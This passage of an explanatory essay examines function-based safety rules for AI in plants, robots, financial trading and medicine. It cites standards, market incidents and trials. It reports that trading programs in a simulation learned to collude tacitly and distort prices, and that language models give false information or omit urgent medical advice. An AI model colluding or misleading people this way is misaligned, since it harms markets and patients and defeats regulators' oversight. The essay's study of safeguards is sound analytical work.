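*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is written for companies that run power stations, waterworks and similar plants. "Operational technology" means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the principles on 3 December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

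CISA and its partner agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect plants to use language models mainly in business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They see more use for smaller predictive models near the machinery, for example to detect a failing pump.

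For AI that does influence a process, the guidance recommends an arrangement much like Simplex. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems, and every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to the network, so that an attacker cannot get in through the AI.

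The Athens participants wanted to bar advanced models from directly controlling infrastructure. CISA and its partners are less strict and advise operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also recognise that people are an unreliable backup. A problem can escalate before the operator notices it, false alarms distract staff, and people who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant by hand.

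The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to choose their own thresholds, so a waterworks could follow all of it and still need someone to work out the 0.26 mg/L threshold.

### Stopping a robot arm in time

Unlike the CISA guidance, ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, sets numerical limits. One part covers the robot and another covers its installation. The standard incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. If a worker has to guide a robot manually from inside its safety fence, for example to teach it a movement, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

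For robots without a fence, one approach is to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. The safety system measures the distance to the nearest person and stops the robot when that distance reaches a minimum:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is how far it travels while braking. C allows for the distance an arm or hand can reach before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

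Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. If the system does not measure the worker's speed, it has to assume the worker is walking briskly towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

- The worker covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
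- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.
- The allowances are 0.20 metres for reach and 0.10 metres for measurement errors.

The minimum distance is therefore 1.19 metres. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking rate, the robot stops in 0.075 seconds and the minimum falls to about 0.61 metres. The robot can slow down as someone approaches, and stop only if they come closer than that.

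The calculation works whether an AI system or a fixed program plans the arm's movements, as long as the robot can always brake as quickly as the engineer assumed, even with its heaviest load. But it can fail if people don't behave as the engineer assumed. A worker running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds and could reach the arm while it was still moving.

### Limits on force and pressure

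The other approach allows contact but limits its force. For steady contact, such as a robot pressing someone against a table, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons on the chest and 65 newtons on the face. The limits for a brief impact are twice as high for most of the body, but not for the head.

The specification also limits pressure, because a small contact area concentrates the force. The same arm can therefore be acceptable with a padded gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. The limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 140 newtons spread over a pad of 50 square centimetres is far below that limit, but a point of one square millimetre reaches it at 1.2 newtons.

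The pressure limits come from measurements of the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. That is a sensible basis for a factory, but the limits may be too high for a frail care home resident.

Stopping the robot does not always end the harm. If an arm pins a worker against a table and its brakes lock, the arm keeps pressing. It must therefore be possible to move the arm without motor power, and the people nearby must know how to do it.

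### What happens when a humanoid loses power?

A fixed robot arm usually has an obvious safe state, with the power off and the brakes on. A humanoid standing on two legs does not, because it needs its motors to stay upright. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". An emergency stop that cut the power to such a robot could cause an accident.

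If the robot is modelled as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 60 kilograms, falling from upright releases roughly 500 joules, and the head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. Twenty kilograms of robot arm moving at 1 metre per second has only 10 joules. From a slight lean, the fall takes about a second, which leaves a person beside the robot little time to get out of the way. The robot may also be carrying something heavy or hot.

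A robot can stand still with its motors on only until the battery runs out. Sitting, kneeling or lying down is a better safe state, but the robot has to lower itself under control. Its battery, leg motors, balance sensors and some of its software then become part of the safety function, and they have to keep working when something else fails. Engineers could apply Simplex by adding a simple backup controller that only makes the robot kneel, but a hard push could leave the robot too far off balance for that to work.

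Other systems also cannot always stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may fly it in a safe circle instead. That works while the fuel lasts. A waterworks can close its valves for a few hours if the town has enough water in storage, and an exchange can halt trading for a few minutes. A power grid cannot pause without causing the blackout that the rule is meant to prevent.

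Existing standards do not cover balancing robots in industry. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. Novanta, a company in the working group for the new standard, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that ISO began work on it in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. By mid-2026, the draft had reached committee consultation, an early stage. DIN also lists it as a planned European standard.

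Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover the humanoid in the hypothetical care home. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is still to come.

China has more ambitious plans. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December, the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including one on electrical safety and one on mechanical safety. The planned standard on ethical design would forbid robots to induce emotional dependence and require them to get a user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026).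 A tester could check for the confirmation fairly easily, but emotional dependence would be much harder to measure than a force.

Research may not fill the gaps quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

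### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, turns some of these engineering ideas into law. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers robots and most other machines. If a machine has some autonomy or its behaviour can evolve, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is close to what Wallis asked for, because the maker has to define the machine's function and keep the machine within it.

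The regulation also treats AI in a safety function more strictly than AI that only runs the machine. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body has to assess it. A robot whose movements are controlled by a neural network, but whose emergency stop and force limits are conventional, does not need this assessment merely because of the network. Makers therefore have a reason to keep the safety device separate and simple. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a safety component whose model the maker trained once and then froze, since the model no longer evolves.

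In 2026, as part of wider amendments to the AI Act, EU lawmakers decided to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation. This decision suits a function-based approach because engineers who already assess presses and robot arms can treat AI as one more cause of familiar hazards. It works better for hazards from a machine's movement, heat or electricity than for hazards from what a robot tells people.

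### Hazards that the device cannot sense

A safety device can act only on what it measures. The interlock at the waterworks measures chlorine, so it would let through water that contained enough chlorine but a dangerous amount of lead. A lead sensor would help, but an engineer has to think of each contaminant first and find a sensor for it that is fast and reliable enough.

The problem is greater for a robot that does many jobs. Suppose the care-home robot brings a resident someone else's pills. It approaches slowly, stops at the right distance and hands them over with a force of 5 newtons. The resident may die even though the robot stayed within every limit in ISO 10218.

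A separate device could prevent some of these mistakes. The robot could carry the pills in a locked drawer that opens only when a barcode on the resident's wristband matches the one on the packet. This ordinary interlock would work even if the robot's AI had confused the two residents. It would not catch an error in the prescription or a wristband on the wrong person, but engineers could test the lock thoroughly and a pharmacist could check the packets.

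No such lock exists for conversation. If the resident asks whether to take a second tablet and the robot wrongly says yes, there is no barcode or force reading to check. A device that could catch the mistake would have to understand the question and know the resident's treatment, which would make it nearly as hard to verify as the robot itself.

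## Can a rule forbid an AI system to crash a financial market?

European law already has a rule close to the op-ed's first prohibition. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, an investment firm must test its trading algorithms to ensure that they do not "contribute to disorderly trading conditions". The article does not define "disorderly" numerically, so in practice the prohibition depends on narrower limits. Some apply to one firm's orders, while others stop trading across the whole market.

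### Limits on one firm's orders

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) says a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes. Suppose a customer with a $10 million limit has already bought $9.8 million of shares. If the customer's program then tries to buy another $500,000, the broker's software should reject the order before it reaches the exchange. The same check applies whether a person, a simple script or a neural network produced the order.

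RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted it in 2016, goes into more detail. Among other things, a trading firm must have:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range
- caps on the value and size of an order, and on the number of messages the firm sends
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a staff member turns it back on
- a kill function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders
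- alerts within five seconds of a problem

These controls work much like the interlocks in a chemical plant. But both sets of rules let the firm set most of the numerical limits itself, and a firm that profits from trading has a reason to set them high. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which summarizes inspection findings by the US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports that some firms set unreasonable capital thresholds and some exempted certain types of order from the checks.

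### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One old feature of the program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. A change in 2005 disabled that check, and nobody retested the feature. In July 2012, a technician replaced the feature with new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old feature on the eighth server, which sent orders without stopping.

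In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

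A simple limit could have stopped this within about a second. The unwanted shares accumulated at about $2.5 million a second on average in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Instead, it relied on people watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits. Its systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

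Rule 15c3-5 already required an automatic firm-wide limit, but Knight had reviewed its compliance and wrongly concluded that its controls were good enough. The SEC fined the firm $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The case supports the op-ed's view that businesses neglect obvious safeguards. It also shows why a limit has to act before the trade, since a kill function cancels only unexecuted orders and could not have undone Knight's 4 million trades.

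### Stopping the whole market

US exchanges also have halts that apply to everyone. Since 2013, the thresholds have depended on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls below its previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, under the same condition |
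| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Separate rules pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price presses against a band around its recent average.

These thresholds define the size and time period of a crash, but they do not forbid one. A market is supposed to fall when the news is bad enough. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the first threshold, a 7% fall, halted trading on four days. The index still closed 12% down on one of them, 16 March. A law against causing a 7% fall would have punished people for selling shares in airlines that had stopped flying.

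The halt is therefore a safety device that gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. It can also backfire. China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. The market hit both thresholds on two of those days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

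Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, US share prices began to fall sharply, and within about 15 minutes the Dow Jones index was 9% below its previous close. It recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide trading halt did not take effect because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow. Today's rules would have stopped trading, because the S&P 500 fell by more than 8%.

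The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account in September 2010. It begins with an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. The firm's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then quickly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

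An automatic five-second pause in the futures market allowed prices there to start recovering. By then, however, the systems of many firms that normally traded individual stocks had paused their trading in response to the sudden price moves. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left the stock market with very few buyers.

Others disagreed about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the large sale made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted, and that more than half of it came after prices had begun to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied records of the futures trades and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their behaviour when prices fell. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper of the same name, put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets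 in line. In 2015, US authorities said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016.

Several of these explanations could be partly right. That is a problem for a rule against crashing the market, because investigators with complete trading records and years to study them still could not agree on which system would have broken it.

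### A crash in which everyone obeys the limits

A simplified example shows how a market can fall a long way without any single system breaching its limits. Suppose 100 funds each use a program that sells $100 million of shares, and no more, once the market has fallen by a set percentage. Every $1 billion of sales pushes the market down another 0.6%. Bad news then pushes the market down 1%.

If the funds' selling points are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, ten of them sell after the first 1% fall. Their sales push the market down further, which makes a few more sell, but each round of sales is smaller than the last. The fall stops at 2.5%, after 25 funds have sold.

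Now suppose all 100 funds use the same model, which sells when the market falls 1%. Together they sell $10 billion, which pushes the market down another 6%. The total fall of 7% is enough to halt trading across the United States.

Each program stays within the same $100 million limit in both cases. A tester who examined one program could not tell which market it would end up in, because that depends on what the other 99 funds do. For the same reason, the stress tests in RTS 6 cannot show whether a firm's systems would make a hectic market worse. They require a firm to run its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, which shows only whether the systems can cope with such a market.

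Rules can still forbid a single system to do some things that move the market, such as spoofing or sending unlimited orders. A low enough limit on each fund's sales would also reduce the damage. In the example, a limit of $10 million would keep the fall to 1.6% even if every fund used the same model. But it would prevent funds from selling for ordinary reasons, such as paying out money to investors.

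### Do AI traders act alike?

The example assumes that funds using the same model sell at the same time. Researchers have begun to test whether AI traders do this.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader received some private information about an asset and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than the human subjects had. However, the researchers could induce the models to herd when following others was the best strategy by telling them to maximise profit.

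This result is reassuring about one kind of herding but not the kind in the example. The traders in the experiment had different private information. In a real panic, thousands of copies of a model may read the same headline and reach the same conclusion without reacting to each other.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies collusion instead. It simulates a market in which programs learn by trial and error which trades make money. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and all made higher profits. In some simulations, each program held back because aggressive trading would prompt the others to retaliate. In others, a few early losses had left all the programs with the same bias against aggressive strategies that would have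 been profitable in the long run.

The study used simple programs in an artificial market, so it is not evidence that AI systems collude on real exchanges. It does show that programs can distort prices together even though a regulator could inspect one of them and find no message to a rival and no instruction to collude.

The Bank of England is also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents might herd, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from its deputy governor for financial stability to a parliamentary committee (Breeden, 2026). The same work could explore whether the agents' goals should take public policy into account. For example, a developer might train an agent to sell more slowly in a falling market. But a fund whose agent held back would lose money to funds whose agents did not, so few firms would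 do this unless a regulator required it of everyone.

### What financial regulators now say about AI

The Bank of England's view changed noticeably in 2026. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 had warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions, which could amplify a shock. In her letter of 1 April 2026, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI (AI that can take actions by itself, such as placing a trade) in a way that would threaten the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly.

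In her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that the Bank's frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) reported that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if AI systems malfunctioned. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that the question was now "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours". This is a better question than whether each firm's model works well, because the funds in the example all had models that worked as intended.

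The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has focused on how firms manage AI. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" on subjects such as human oversight, testing and dependence on outside suppliers (Orrick, 2026). These are mostly process rules, and they apply to individual institutions.

From 2011, US bank regulators' main guidance on how banks should build, check and supervise their models was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover the AI systems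 that worry the Bank of England most. It also sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which follows a recent executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated it is. For the OCC, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank may also record what a system is not designed to do, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).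 The framework is very close to the function-based approach, but it doesn't create enforceable requirements either. Rule 15c3-5 remains enforceable against brokers, whatever kind of AI produces the order.

Regulators have more urgent concerns about AI than trading. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, while European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Several of the article's sources were worried about cyberattacks.

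### Can stress tests and concentration limits deal with the shared risk?

A defender of function-based rules could concede that testing one AI system cannot show whether it would cause a market crash, but argue that regulators should test the whole market instead. Regulators already ask banks to show that they could survive a hypothetical recession. They could also ask funds how their AI systems would respond to a sudden 5% fall in the market, then add up how much the funds would try to sell.

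This would help by revealing whether the funds share a selling threshold, which no fund could see by itself. A regulator could also test a model in a simulated market against many copies of itself, which would expose the problem in the example. Breeden describes plans to include AI scenarios in the Bank of England's wider stress tests. But these tests have the same weaknesses as the simulated trials of the chlorine controller, and a model update could make an annual test out of date within weeks.

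The other remedy is to limit how many firms rely on the same model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards one or a few producers, and warn of systemic risk if many firms across the economy use the same ones. In the example with 100 funds, the effect of a limit depends on how different the permitted models are:

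| Models in use | Each model sells after a fall of | Funds that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, used by 100 funds | 1% | 100 | 7% |
| Two, used by 50 funds each | 1% and 3% | 100 | 7% |
| Five, used by 20 funds each | 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% | 20 | 2.2% |
| Five similar ones, used by 20 funds each | 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3% | 100 | 7% |

With two models, the first 50 funds push the market down to 4%, which makes the other 50 sell as well. The fall stops early with five very different models, but not with five similar ones. A legal limit on each supplier's market share might therefore not prevent a crash, because five suppliers might train their models on much the same data.

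Governments have not gone as far as limiting market share. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets regulators oversee the services it provides to financial firms. According to Breeden, it had not designated any by April 2026, although a parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. This oversight is mainly meant to prevent a supplier's failure from disrupting its customers, whereas the model in the example causes a crash while working perfectly.

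Regulators would also need to know which firms use which models, and for what. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes the FSB's work on how authorities can monitor AI use, including firms' reliance on a few suppliers. A list of suppliers would be a start, but it wouldn't show whether funds give their models the same instructions, which can happen even when the models differ. To find a point at which several systems would all sell, the regulator would have to compare how they trade.

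## What does "don't kill the patients" require of medical AI?

A workable rule against killing patients has to be comparative. For a stated group of patients, the system must not do worse than a stated alternative by more than a stated margin. The rule cannot require that nobody die while an AI system is involved, because some patients die under excellent care and nearly every effective treatment harms somebody. It also cannot always require prolonging life. Coiera, in *First compute no harm*, asks whether an algorithm may suggest withdrawing aggressive care from a dying patient, or should recommend persisting with futile treatment.

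### How much worse still counts as "no worse"?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to set the doses of a blood thinner for its older patients. Pharmacists do this now, and 10% of the patients have a serious bleed or blood clot within three months. Before testing the system in a trial, the hospital decides to accept a rate of up to 12%, perhaps because the system also works at night, when no pharmacist is on duty. The difference of 2 percentage points is the *non-inferiority margin*, which is how much worse the results can be and still count as "no worse".

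The hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to the pharmacists and 1,000 to the AI system. In the pharmacists' group, 100 patients have a bleed or clot, compared with 105 in the AI system's group. The AI system's rate is 0.5 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The system fails because the trial has not ruled out an increase of more than 2 points. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.3 points lower to 1.3 points higher, and the system would pass even though its patients did slightly worse.

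An ordinary comparison would be much easier to pass. The smaller trial found no statistically significant difference between the AI system and the pharmacists, but a trial with 20 patients would rarely find one. A non-inferiority trial requires the developer to collect enough data to rule out serious harm.

Setting the margin means deciding how much risk is tolerable, since 2 percentage points could mean 200 more people harmed for every 10,000 treated. The hospital should also compare every new version with the pharmacists. If it compared each version only with the one before, five replacements that each used up the whole margin would raise the rate from 10% to 20%.

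An average can also hide harm to a smaller group. If the AI system's rate were 17% for the 10% of patients with kidney disease and 9% for everyone else, its overall rate would be 9.8%. The system would still beat the pharmacists overall, so the hospital might need a separate limit for patients with kidney disease.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a real test of this kind in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the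 rest.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%. The detection rates in the second row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
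|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the trial did not show that AI support reduced them. It did rule out a rise of 20%, though only just, and would have failed with a margin of 15%. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The "no worse" result was still useful because AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

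The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been larger by then, and some might never have made the woman ill. The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but confirming it will take longer follow-up.

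The trial did not show whether AI support prevents deaths. Interval cancers are a sensible early substitute, and the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89). But few women die of breast cancer within two years of a screening, so comparing deaths would take many more years or far more women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors' diagnostic performance is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. Even for breast screening, a regulator who required evidence about deaths would not have it yet.

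The trial also tested only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Version 2.1 might do better in a trial, but it would send different mammograms to a second radiologist, and the Swedish trial did not test that.

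### Hard limits on insulin

Rules can be firmer for a system with a narrower function, such as an automated insulin system for type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious and kill them, while too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

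In this imaginary example, one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by about 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the patient's glucose is 120. The system could have these limits:

- **Maximum dose:** The pump delivers at most one unit above the patient's usual needs in any two hours, unless the patient confirms a meal. One extra unit would bring the glucose down to about 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. Five could be fatal.
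- **Suspension:** The pump stops if glucose falls below 70 or the controller predicts that it will within 30 minutes. It has to act early because insulin keeps working for hours after delivery.
- **Alarms:** A loud alarm sounds at 55, because the patient then needs sugar and stopping the pump is too slow. Other alarms warn of a blocked tube or a lost sensor signal.
- **Restart:** The pump resumes a low preset dose after two hours at most, unless the patient intervenes, because having no insulin is safe only for a while.

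A tester can check all of these with simulated glucose readings, whatever kind of AI calculates the dose. But the right numbers vary between patients. One unit might lower a small child's glucose by 200 mg/dL, so a maximum dose that protects an adult could kill the child. A standard can require the pump to enforce a maximum dose, but a clinician has to set it for each patient.

Alarms are harder to specify than doses, because staff and patients start to ignore them if there are too many. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* lists requirements for an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. Clinicians must be able to override the pump manually, and the pump must avoid "alert fatigue or overload". To test the second requirement, someone would have to set a numerical limit, such as two false alarms a day.

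The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) has cleared UpDoc, an app that combines a language model with fixed limits and tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets each patient's starting dose, maximum dose and rules for adjustment, and the app also limits how much the dose can change at once. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the patient's glucose is low, the app can tell them to eat something sweet. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose.

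This arrangement works like the cap on the chlorine dose and has the same weakness. If the app recorded a spoken glucose reading of 180 as 280, the algorithm could calculate the wrong dose even if it worked correctly. The limit on each change would reduce the harm but would not reveal that the reading was wrong.

### When advice leaves something out

Medical advice has no safety limit comparable to a drug's maximum dose. A chatbot can harm a patient by recommending the wrong drug (an error of commission) or by failing to mention an urgent test (an error of omission).

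*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error using 100 cases from ten specialties. The cases came from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

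The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. Following this adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system in the study, yet the adviser would satisfy a rule that penalised only harmful actions.

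The percentages measure potential harm rather than actual injuries to patients. The marking was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. But every model did worse after changes to details that should not have affected its advice, so a good score on one set of cases may overstate how well a model handles others.

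*IatroBench* (2026), using a different method, also found that omission was the larger problem across six models. On its harm scales, the models' average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six had commission scores below 0.5. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, which weakens comparisons between models. Newer models have since replaced most of the six.

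Putting a doctor in charge does not fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. But the doctors often left out good recommendations the AI had made, and those who used it still scored below the leading models working alone.

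On this test, the best models would probably meet a requirement to do no worse than a generalist without AI. Whether they meet a requirement to match a specialist would be harder to judge, because specialists wrote the marking scheme and the study did not measure how often specialists themselves would make errors. A patient who cannot see any doctor may otherwise get no advice at all, and even the weakest model did better than that.

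### Renewing a prescription

A system that renews prescriptions falls between the insulin pump and the chatbot. For a common blood pressure drug, it could follow fixed rules: never exceed the prescribed dose, never renew without a recent kidney test, and never renew if the patient is pregnant. A tester could use made-up patient records to check that the system follows these rules.

The remaining risk is mostly that the system will miss something a doctor might notice when renewing the same prescription, such as that the patient sounds breathless or no longer needs the drug. Refusing a renewal can also do harm, because the patient may run out of pills. The standard would therefore need to set a deadline, such as one working day, for passing every refused request to a clinician. It would also need to require a comparison between what the system detects and what doctors notice when they renew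 prescriptions.

### What the FDA regulates

The FDA's approach is largely function-based because it classifies products by their intended use. In a 2026 paper quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA assigns devices to Class I, II or III in order of increasing risk.

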